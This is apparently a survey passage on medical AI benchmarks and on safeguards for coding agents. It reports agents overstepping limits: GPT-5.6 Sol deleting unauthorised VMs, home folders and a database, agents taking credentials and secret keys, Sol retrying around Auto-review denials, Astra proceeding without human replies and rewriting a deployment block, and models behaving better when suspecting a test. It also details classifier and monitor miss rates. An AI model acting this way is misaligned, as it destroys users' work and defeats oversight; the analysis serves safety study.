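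When HealthBench came out, frontier models had doubled their average scores within a year, but their worst-case performance was still about a third lower than their average. According to the survey, they also remained unreliable at handling emergencies and asking for context. Worst-of-k, the score for the worst of k answers to the same question, penalizes only inconsistency, so a model that recommends the same wrong dose 16 times scores no lower on it than on the average. It also doesn't distinguish dangerous answers from ones that are merely incomplete or badly explained.

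In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports average scores on HealthBench but no worst-of-k results. It corrected Astra's figures on September 22, 2026, after finding a mistake in how it had set up the tests:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Professional (clinicians' requests) | 60.5 | 64.7 |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (1,000 difficult conversations) | 33.1 | 36.6 |
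| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that at least two physicians validated) | 95.5 | 95.5 |

These scores include an adjustment for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. On HealthBench Professional, for example, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. OpenAI now considers the Professional version the most informative and thinks the original HealthBench is close to the point where further differences are mostly noise.

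Models now score higher than doctors on this kind of test. When OpenAI introduced HealthBench Professional, The Decoder reported that answers written by physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7, compared with 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in a version of ChatGPT made for clinicians. But the consensus score has hardly changed. GPT-5-thinking had already reached 95.7 in OpenAI's earlier figures, and Astra scored 95.4 before the length adjustment. The remaining points could be mistakes that newer models still make or disagreements about grading. An average can't show whether any of them are missed emergencies, which would matter more than all the gains elsewhere in the table.

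### Severe errors are mostly omissions

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, graded medical advice by the harm it could do. They built 100 cases in 10 specialties from real electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care doctors write to specialists for advice. They then made 10 variants of each case, changing details that should not affect the advice. For each case, three physicians rated possible actions (4,249 across all cases) on a nine-point scale, considering both the harm of taking a bad action and the harm of leaving out a good one. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians gave it the most extreme rating.

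The 2026 revision of the study covers 20 recent language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% of cases for the best system and 24.6% for the worst. Doing nothing could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, so the rate was more than 90% lower with the best system but only about a third lower with the worst.

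More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to order a critical test. The rest were harmful recommendations. In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of a cancer drug and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised canceling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, proposed giving the infusion more slowly, after other drugs to prevent a reaction.

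Most ways of making a model more careful are poorly suited to omissions, which make up a large share of the errors. A confidence threshold can block a statement that is probably wrong, but it won't catch a missing urgent test when every sentence in the answer is right. Refusing to answer makes omissions worse, and a model that refused every case would do no better than the 37% for doing nothing.

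Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their automated grader was strict and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counseling or follow-up, which a doctor reading the answer might have arranged anyway. The rates therefore probably overstate the danger when a competent doctor uses the advice. A patient reading the answer alone is much less likely to notice what is missing.

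A few errors can account for most of the harm in an answer. Wu and colleagues' main score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. If an answer has ten mild errors and one severe one, the severe error makes up 71% of the total weight of 34. It would make up only 9% if all errors counted equally.

Models can also leave out more on some subjects than on others. *IatroBench* (2026) scores the harm from omissions on a scale from 0 to 4. GPT-5.2 scored 0 on several "Golden Hour" scenarios. But it averaged 3.2 on one scenario about harm reduction (making a risky behavior such as drug use less dangerous), while four of the other five models averaged 0.2 or less. A developer who looked only at the "Golden Hour" scenarios would conclude that GPT-5.2 rarely withholds important help.

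### Do better general models make fewer severe errors?

In the first version of the NOHARM study, models' general ability predicted their safety poorly. Larger models and models that reasoned better showed more restraint (roughly, they made fewer inappropriate recommendations), but they were not reliably safer or more complete. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively small and fast model, made 11.8 severe errors per 100 cases, compared with 13.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 14.5 for GPT-5. Restraint alone won't prevent severe errors if most of them are omissions.

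In the revised study, the clinical search tools had the lowest rates of severe error and did better as a group than the top four general models. Asking the general models for a complete plan narrowed the gap, although the same request made the clinical tools slightly worse. This suggests the general models left some things out because they misjudged how much detail the doctor wanted, which is easier to fix than a lack of knowledge.

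Having one model review another's answer also helped, as long as a strong model did the final review. Teams of models from different companies scored 2.6 percentage points higher than models that reviewed their own work. The gain was small, but it shows that the models didn't always make the same mistakes, even though models from different companies often do.

All the models did worse when the researchers changed irrelevant details of a case. A model that recommends the right test for one patient may omit it for another whose record mentions an old, unrelated illness. Testing a model once on 100 cases without such changes would not reveal this problem.

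### Missed emergencies and false alarms

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. Under-triage sends a patient to less urgent care than they need, and over-triage sends them to more urgent care than they need. For the ChatGPT Health study mentioned earlier, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 descriptions of patients and varied each one 16 ways, for example by changing the patient's race or adding a friend who played down the symptoms.

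In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department. In 83 of 128 responses about patients who could have stayed at home (64.8%), it unnecessarily advised seeing a doctor, usually at a routine appointment. It sent none of these patients to the emergency department.

The under-triage figure is based on a narrow set of cases. The 64 responses came from only four descriptions, covering an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. ChatGPT Health under-triaged that patient 88% of the time, compared with 16% for the diabetic patient. In a separate test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, it recognized the emergency in all 128 responses. It handled textbook emergencies well but did badly on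 at least one case where the danger lay in how the illness was developing. In one answer, it identified a rising carbon dioxide level as an early sign of failing breathing but reasoned that this didn't prove immediate danger.

The format of the test also affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues had ChatGPT Health choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave the same 60 descriptions to six other models. On the four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time in the original format and 50% when they answered in ordinary prose. Every failure in prose was advice to see a doctor the same day, which graders had to count as "within 24 to 48 hours" because the scale had no closer option. In 60% of the prose answers, the models also advised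 more urgent care on a condition that the patient still had to check or report.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues show that 51.6% is a poor estimate of how often people with emergencies get bad advice from a chatbot. In an earlier experiment, they gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a different asthma case. It recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to pick a lettered answer, and in all 25 when it could write freely. The researchers could not test ChatGPT Health itself, so their results don't show that it is safe.

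When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, it said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). Ramaswamy and colleagues respond to such disclaimers that millions of people will use these products for triage anyway, which is surely right. OpenAI also wants ChatGPT to recognize when a health question needs more context and to help people understand when to seek care, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*.

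Other systems have missed fewer emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* found that the chatbots under-triaged 5.5% of psychiatric emergencies, and those that missed fewer tended to over-triage more. It also reports that OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of emergencies on the ChatGPT Health cases. The rate was 25% when the description contained only symptoms and zero when it included test results, which most people at home don't have.

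The most recent comparison comes from Cortico, a Canadian company that sells clinical software. In *AI can pass medical exams, but clinical safety remains a problem*, Van Oyen (2026) reports how 20 models assessed intake summaries for 900 synthetic patients, 640 of whom had serious conditions. The six highest-scoring models missed 1.9% to 2.5% of the serious cases and over-escalated 27% to 29% of the benign ones. The older GPT-5.2 also missed about 2% of the serious cases, but it over-escalated 40% of the benign ones. Newer models therefore seem better at telling serious cases from benign ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost about 48 times as much to run as its GPT-6 Luna, but each missed 14 serious cases.

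Eleven of Astra's 14 misses were among the 25 patients with pancreatic cancer, a miss rate of 44%, compared with 0.5% for all other patients and 2.2% overall. Voting among several answers would probably not help the patients with pancreatic cancer much, because an error this concentrated is likely to recur across answers. A rule that sends patients with certain combinations of symptoms for a scan might help them more.

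Cortico's *MedSafe-Dx Leaderboard* counts a missed serious case as seven times as bad as a false alarm. Under that weighting, following the advice of a model with a 2% miss rate and a 28% false positive rate is better than sending everyone home only if at least about 4% of patients are serious cases. Most of the benchmark's synthetic patients were serious cases, but the share might be below 4% at a service that mostly handles colds and sore muscles. The ranking is also weak evidence of how the models compare, because the patients' symptoms came from a statistical model, the severity labels were based mostly on the condition rather than on doctors' judgments of each patient, and three of the four highest-scoring models helped build the benchmark.

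### Do models ask for missing facts?

Abstaining in medicine often means asking a question before giving advice. *CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested whether models do this, using 500 cases adapted from medical conversations. It revealed each patient's account in up to three stages. At each stage, the right response was to ask for more information, suggest self-care, recommend a nonurgent visit to a professional, or recommend urgent care.

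Models give better medical advice when they have all the relevant facts than when they need to ask for more. When the right response was to ask for more information, 11 models did so only 19.0% of the time. A short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented raised this to 33.5%. The most common mistake was to recommend a nonurgent visit straight away. With the instruction, the models' accuracy on the publicly released cases was 58.4% across all stages and 73.9% at the final stage, when they had the patient's whole account.

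Hua and colleagues conclude that better prompting won't easily solve the problem. Their test is weak evidence for that, because they told models to favor action and never mentioned asking questions. An instruction such as "if you need another fact to judge the urgency, ask for it first" might work much better.

The scoring also penalizes mixed answers, because each response gets only one label. When Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT "I feel dizzy," it advised sitting down, listed symptoms that would justify calling 911, and then asked several useful questions. They wanted the questions to stand out, since a dizzy person may not read that far. But someone having a stroke might benefit more from reading the warning first, so an answer like this isn't clearly a failure.

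Models differed greatly in which mistakes they made. These are results for four of them with the short instruction:

| | Urgent cases missed | False urgent warnings | Unnecessary or premature advice to see a professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 9.8% | 16.5% | 56.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13.7% | 8.3% | 48.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.5% | 8.3% | 35.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 37.3% | 6.0% | 14.6% |

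Among these four, the models that missed fewer urgent cases also sent people to a professional too soon or for no reason more often. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best overall score of the 11 models but missed almost a quarter of the urgent cases, so a hospital that chose by overall score would miss more emergencies than with either of the first two models. The test had only 51 urgent cases, and a length limit may have cut off some answers before the recommendation, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

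A false alarm usually leads to an unnecessary appointment, some expense and some worry for the patient. If many people go to the emergency department unnecessarily, they also delay care for others. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* describes a randomized trial in which participants judged how urgently people in written cases needed care, before and after using either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app. The ChatGPT group's accuracy was 54.8% before and 54.2% after.

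That flat average hid a shift toward caution. With ChatGPT, the share of emergencies that participants recognized rose from 68% to 91%, although there were too few emergencies to rule out chance, and the share of self-care cases they judged correctly fell from 16% to 8%. With Ada, the self-care share rose from 13% to 37%. Participants also recognized more emergencies with Ada, but that increase could be due to chance too. So software can reassure people who don't need a doctor without obviously making them miss emergencies. But participants who started out wrong accepted Ada's correct advice only 37% of the time.

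### Warning clinicians about likely errors

Doctors don't always use good advice either. In a randomized study, Wu and colleagues had 101 US physicians write plans for six NOHARM cases each, with or without AI. Those who could use GPT-5.4 did better than those limited to conventional resources, but still scored lower than many AI systems alone. Some barely used the assistant, and those who used it sent an average of only 1.8 messages per case. They often left out appropriate steps it suggested. If they had added all of its recommendations to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both the plans they submitted and the advice GPT-5.4 gave them.

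A doctor who feels sure of a wrong diagnosis has no reason to ask an AI model for advice. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, ran into this problem with a tool called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that clinicians used the first version, which gave feedback only on request, in about 60% of visits. The tool could not prevent errors in the other visits.

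For the second version, in January 2025, Penda made the tool run in the background. It checks the record at set points in a visit, such as after the clinician enters the vital signs and main complaint, and again after the history and examination. A green signal means the tool found no problem. A yellow signal marks a possible concern that the clinician can choose to read. A red signal marks a likely serious error that the clinician has to look at before continuing, though in every case the clinician still makes the decision.

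Penda and OpenAI, whose model powers AI Consult, compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, some by clinicians who had the tool and some by clinicians who didn't. Independent physicians reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. This is some of the best evidence that a model can reduce medical errors in practice, since it comes from ordinary patient visits. However, the reviewers could judge only what clinicians had written down, and AI Consult also points out gaps in the notes, so part of the improvement may reflect better record-keeping. The study found no statistically significant difference in whether patients later said they felt better. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover anyway, so even a real benefit would be hard to detect that way.

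The three levels are meant to limit alert fatigue, where clinicians see so many unhelpful warnings that they stop reading them. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research showing that doctors often override medication alerts. Suppose 5% of visits contain a serious error, and a tool gives a red warning for 80% of those and 5% of the others. In 1,000 visits it would give about 88 red warnings, only 40 of them correct. Moving the less certain warnings to yellow would make the red ones more believable, but clinicians could then ignore yellow warnings about real errors.

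## Can agents be kept from irreversible mistakes?

A doctor can ignore bad advice from a model, but an agent carries out its own decisions, often before anyone has read them, and people can't always reverse the results.

Whether an action is irreversible depends on how hard it would be to undo in that setting. Deleting a folder of temporary files does no harm, because a program can create them again. The same command in a company's production system, the one its customers use, could destroy years of records. Programmers usually keep code in Git, which stores earlier versions, so they can restore a deleted file in seconds if they had saved it there. Otherwise, they may never recover it. Sending data can be irreversible too, since nobody can recall a password after an agent has published it. The harm scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reflects these differences.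 It runs from 0 for overwriting a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a production database, to 10 for leaking a company's entire source code.

Agents take so many actions that even a tiny risk per action adds up. If each action has a probability $p$ of causing a disaster, and a check independently stops a fraction $r$ of the dangerous actions, the chance of at least one disaster in $n$ actions is

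$$1 - \left(1 - p(1-r)\right)^n$$

If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, an agent with no check has an 18% chance of causing one over 2,000 actions. A check that stops 89% of dangerous actions reduces that to about 2%. But the check has to be that good on the mistakes this agent makes. If half of those mistakes are of a kind the check always misses, the chance can't fall below 9.5%.

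### Training agents to leave users' work alone

A coding agent often works in the same folder as its user. If it finds a change it didn't make, it may treat the change as an error and restore the old version, which erases the user's work. OpenAI noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits like this. The *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the training OpenAI used in response. During reinforcement learning, a simulated user made edits that conflicted with the agent's work, and the agent received a reward for not reverting them.

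OpenAI also built a test of whether agents preserve users' changes and avoid destructive actions. The scores below come from that card and from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The last two columns show a harder test, in which an agent must undo its own changes after a long session without touching the user's. In every column, 1 is a perfect score.

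| Model | Avoids destructive actions | Undoes its own changes perfectly | Preserves the user's work while undoing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | – | – |

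Failures on the first test fell from 34% with GPT-5-Codex to 12% with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI deliberately puts changes where the agent might overwrite them, so these are not failure rates in ordinary use.

Training may not explain all of the improvement. The largest jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says the company also added instructions telling the agent to clarify conflicting edits with the user. OpenAI later confirmed that it had tested earlier models with extra prompting to be cautious. It trained GPT-5.6 to do without that prompting, and Sol scored 0.83, compared with 0.88 for GPT-5.5 in a new run of the test. Sol may therefore have learned as much caution as GPT-5.5 and scored lower only because it had less help from its instructions.

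The undo test shows that the training was narrow. GPT-5.3-Codex did much better than its predecessor at leaving conflicting edits alone, but it preserved the user's work less often when it had to undo its own changes. OpenAI then trained its agents on that situation as well, and scores rose considerably, but GPT-5.5 still failed to preserve the user's work in more than 40% of these difficult cases.

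An agent that did nothing would overwrite nothing and score perfectly, so OpenAI also reports how often a model completes the task correctly without overwriting anything it shouldn't. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did so in 44% of attempts. That means Sol preserved everything but got the task wrong in about 39% of attempts.

### The deleted home folders

In the GPT-5.6 system card, dated July 9, 2026, OpenAI warned that Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though it called the absolute rates low. It attributed the problem to overeagerness and to treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed. In one case at OpenAI, a user authorized Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a server). Sol couldn't find machines with those names, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed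 working folders. It later acknowledged that unsaved work might have been lost.

Within about a week, users reported losses of their own. The AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer said that Sol had removed almost all the files on his Mac, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran destructive tests nobody had asked for.

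Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's Codex team, described how the deletions most commonly happened in a statement reposted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Users had given the agent full access to their computers without enabling automatic review of its actions. They had also turned off the sandbox, a barrier that limits which files and networks an agent can reach. The agent then tried to point HOME, a variable that tells programs where a user's personal files are, to a temporary folder. When it cleaned up, it deleted the real home folder by mistake. This can happen if, for instance, the new value applies to one command but not to the next.

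If HOME had pointed to the temporary folder, the deletion would have been harmless. The agent failed to check which folder it was about to delete, and training it to respect other people's edits does little to prevent that mistake. GPT-5.3-Codex, which scored 0.88 on the destructive-action test, had reportedly made a similar one. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT 5.3 Codex erases entire hard drive thanks to tiny error* describes a script that was supposed to remove temporary folders but wiped a user's drive because of a misplaced backslash.

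Vaughan claims that no reported deletion happened inside the sandbox or in a mode that required approval. That is plausible, but Sottiaux said only that full access without a sandbox was the most common setting. The mistake with HOME also doesn't explain how Lemos lost a database.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare and said they shouldn't happen even in the unprotected mode. A handful of reports isn't enough to judge how rare the deletions are. That would also require the number of sessions run in that mode, and someone who lost only a few files may never have complained.

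The company later told Codex not to reuse system variables such as HOME, strengthened the automatic checks on high-risk deletions and added further training, according to 0dev's *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*. The first fix helps because the agent no longer has to work out which folder the variable points to, but it doesn't prevent other kinds of mistakes. In an unverified account, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the GitHub user lasertiger complained that the newer GPT-6 Sol had wrecked a server it was only supposed to restart.

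### What improved with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra takes far fewer destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI tested models on simulated office work, such as email and project management, with ambiguous instructions and files or records that were easy to confuse. With no instruction to ask before risky steps, Sol took a destructive action in 2.9% of cases and Astra in 0.0%, though a rate that rounds to 0.0% could still be almost 1 in 2,000. Because the test covered office software, it is only indirect evidence about slips like the one with HOME.

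OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff in a simulated workspace, with each model taking over for the final turn. A monitor looked for severe misbehavior, which OpenAI defines as actions a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval. It flagged 73 of Sol's responses and 34 of Astra's. Astra's reasoning showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol, which could explain some of its good behavior. But when OpenAI left out every task where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

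Astra still receives about one severe flag per 1,600 tasks. If that rate applied elsewhere, a company that ran 1,000 tasks would have a 47% chance of at least one severe flag. Most of the flagged actions might do no lasting damage. In one flagged task, a user wanted emergency changes deployed from unreviewed code, and Astra rewrote the script that was supposed to block such deployments.

### Checking each action before it runs

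Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked users to approve each command or file change. Users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" much like clinicians' alert fatigue. Auto mode replaces most of these requests with an automatic check.

File reads skip the check because they can't change anything, and edits inside the project folder skip it because a user can review them with Git. Nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project, goes to a classifier, which in the original version was the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. It has more than 20 rules for what to block, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or changes to shared systems that the agent didn't create. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning toward blocking. If it flags the action, it reasons through the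 same information before making a final decision.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive but mistaken justification can't influence the result. By default, the classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized. For example, when a user said "cancel my job," an agent looked for the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is meant to block this because the job could belong to someone else. The agent's choice resembles Sol's choice of three other virtual machines.

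Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

| | Ordinary actions blocked | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

In 2,000 harmless actions, the quick check alone would raise about 170 false alarms and the full system about eight. A false alarm usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the reason for the block and looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the user takes over.

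The 17% miss rate is about nine of the 52 cases, so the true rate for such cases could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it, so a detector of high stakes would not have helped. Independent researchers have reported a much higher miss rate on requests they had deliberately made ambiguous.

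Apollo Research has since attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of dangerous behavior, and Anthropic improved it, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's examples fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it hadn't merely learned the examples. It now checks for unsaved work before a Git command that could discard it, because the text of a command doesn't show what it will destroy.

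OpenAI has a similar system for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies any action that would cross the sandbox's boundary. The system became available about three months before the July deletions, most of which happened to people who hadn't turned it on.

Blocking an action works only if the agent doesn't find another way to do the same thing. When OpenAI started test sessions at the point where Auto-review had just denied a request, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial 5% of the time, mostly by retrying something similar, while Astra never tried to. OpenAI wrote this test after it had finished training Astra, so Astra could not have trained on it.

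### Are people better at catching dangerous commands?

Anthropic made auto mode the default for many of its customers in August 2026, partly because of an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each tester used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study, and one approval request contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

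The two kinds of reviewer missed many of the same commands:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, about 5%. If these testers had reviewed every command after auto mode did, the share caught would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Review by an inattentive person therefore adds almost nothing. In the earlier example of 2,000 actions, a reviewer who catches 13.6% of dangerous commands lowers the chance of a disaster only from 18% to 16%.

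The experiment probably understates how well people review commands at work. The testers weren't using their own files, so they had nothing to lose by approving a bad command. They knew they were taking part in an evaluation, though not what it measured, and may have assumed that nothing could do real damage. A developer with access to a live customer database would presumably read more carefully. The test may also have been easy for the classifier, because the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in real work, whether a command is a mistake often depends on what the user meant. The headline comparison also omits how many harmless commands each side would have rejected.

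Still, the setting is unlikely to explain the whole result. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Similar fatigue is likely in real work, where sessions are longer.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and by its own figures business customers who use auto mode propose about 25% more code changes. Evidence that people are poor at reviewing commands strengthens the case for a product that interrupts them less. An outside research company ran the sessions, which reduces this concern somewhat, but Anthropic designed the comparison around typical users rather than careful ones. Despite the headline figures, Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

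Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These data are more realistic than the experiment's, but the comparison is weaker. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages would also change if the safety systems flagged minor problems more readily in one mode.

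For many users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests. About 43% of command-line users have written rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is almost equivalent. Compared with no review, a classifier that misses 11% or even 30% of dangerous actions is a big improvement.

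### Protection that doesn't depend on judgment

A sandbox can prevent damage without having to recognize a dangerous command. By default, Codex can change files only in the current project folder and has no network access. Unless the project folder was the home folder, these limits would have stopped the agent from deleting a user's personal files, however it interpreted HOME. They would normally also keep the agent from reaching a production database on another machine. But the agent can still destroy work in the project folder that the user hasn't saved anywhere else.

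Sandboxes are also inconvenient. Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration and that anything requiring network access breaks the isolation. Many useful tasks need that access, such as installing software or testing a website. Before Auto-review, Codex users who didn't want to keep approving actions had to choose full access, which also removed the sandbox. A slightly weaker protection may therefore prevent more harm if users are less likely to turn it off.

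Permissions limit what an agent's account can do. An account that can read a database but not change it can't delete any records, even if the agent gives the wrong command. But agents sometimes look for other credentials when their own don't work. Sol copied login tokens from hidden files on one machine to another to restart a failed job, and Astra took a secret key from a running service to read messages. Searching for credentials was also one of the few kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI's monitor flagged more often in Astra than in Sol. Permissions are much more reliable when the agent can't reach any stronger credentials.

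Some rules depend on labels. OpenAI has Codex ask for approval whenever it uses an outside tool that the tool's developer has marked as destructive. The rule requires no judgment from the agent, but it fails if the developer forgot to add the label.

Backups work differently, because they reduce the cost of an error rather than its probability. Suppose that losing a database would do 1,000 units of harm, but restoring last night's copy would limit the loss to 50. For the earlier session of 2,000 actions, the expected cost would be:

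| Protection | Chance of a disaster | Harm if it happens | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 1,000 | 181 |
| Person who catches 13.6% | 16% | 1,000 | 159 |
| Classifier that catches 89% | 2.2% | 1,000 | 22 |
| Backup | 18% | 50 | 9 |
| Classifier and backup | 2.2% | 50 | 1 |

In this example, a nightly backup removes more harm than the classifier, even though it doesn't identify dangerous actions. The figures are invented, but the backup does better whenever it removes more than 89% of the harm. It has to be stored where the agent can't delete it, unlike the archive that Gemini made and then deleted in *AgentAbstain*. Someone also has to test that the backup can be restored.

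Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. The system moves a deleted file to a holding area and erases it after, say, 30 days. Shumer's screenshot showed Sol using a command that deletes files permanently instead of moving them to the Trash. If that command had moved the files to a holding area, Shumer could probably have restored them in minutes. The held files take up storage space, and the delay is unsuitable for data that someone has a legal duty to erase at once. Delayed deletion also has to cover every way of deleting data. A safer command for deleting files would not have saved Lemos's database, because the agent cleared its tables by running tests.

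Backups and delayed deletion can't undo a payment or a file leak. A company can delay some of these actions too, for example by holding outgoing payments for an hour. For the rest, it has to prevent mistakes by limiting what the agent can reach or by having someone approve the action.

### Agents that stop and ask

An agent can also abstain by asking the user before it takes a risky step. OpenAI gives its models a confirmation policy, a set of written instructions about when they must get approval, for example before making purchases or sending certain messages. In the simulated office tasks, OpenAI tested the models with and without this policy. The table shows how often they caused unintended outcomes:

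| | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |

Written instructions cut Sol's unauthorized transactions by about four-fifths, almost as much as replacing Sol with Astra did. Models respond much better to these instructions than they did to numerical penalties in the exam experiments, probably because the instructions specify which actions they cover and what to do. The instructions helped much less with data leaks, perhaps because a model can send private information without identifying this as a step it should ask about.

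These rates cover only harmful outcomes, so they don't show how many tasks the agents left unfinished or how often they asked needless questions. OpenAI treats needless questions as a failure and has a separate test for agents that ask permission when the task is already clear. Its closest measure of whether caution hurts performance is the overwriting test, where GPT-5.5 had extra cautious instructions and Sol did not. GPT-5.5 avoided overwriting more often, but the two models were equally likely to both avoid overwriting and get the task right. Among attempts that preserved everything, GPT-5.5 got the task right 50% of the time and Sol 53%. The gap is at most a small loss from caution, and other differences between the models could explain it.

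How often an agent should ask depends on how carefully people answer. Suppose a question takes a minute of someone's time and a wrong deletion would destroy 100 hours of work, or 6,000 minutes. If the person always spots a mistake, asking is worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 6,000. If the person catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as the testers did, that threshold rises to about 1 in 800. After 50 requests the testers caught only 5%, which raises the threshold to 1 in 300, so unnecessary questions make the necessary ones less useful.

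Asking only about irreversible actions would reduce the number of questions. Anthropic's earlier estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible implies about 16 in a session of 2,000. Someone could answer 16 questions in 15 minutes, but 2,000 would take more than 30 hours. If the average risk of disaster is 1 in 10,000 per action and all of it comes from those 16 actions, each has about a 1 in 80 chance of disaster, which is high enough to justify asking even a fairly inattentive person.

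The agent also has to wait for a person to answer. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Astra asked for permission for certain actions in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it had acknowledged in its reasoning that no person had replied. A system can prevent this by blocking the action until a person approves it through a channel the agent can't use.

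People seem to pay more attention when asked to approve a plan than when asked to approve a single action. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Many of the rejected plans were probably safe but not what the user wanted. Still, the rejections suggest that people read plans. An agent that listed everything it intended to delete and asked once might therefore get a more careful answer than one that asked about each file.

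## How can anyone show that a costly error is rare?

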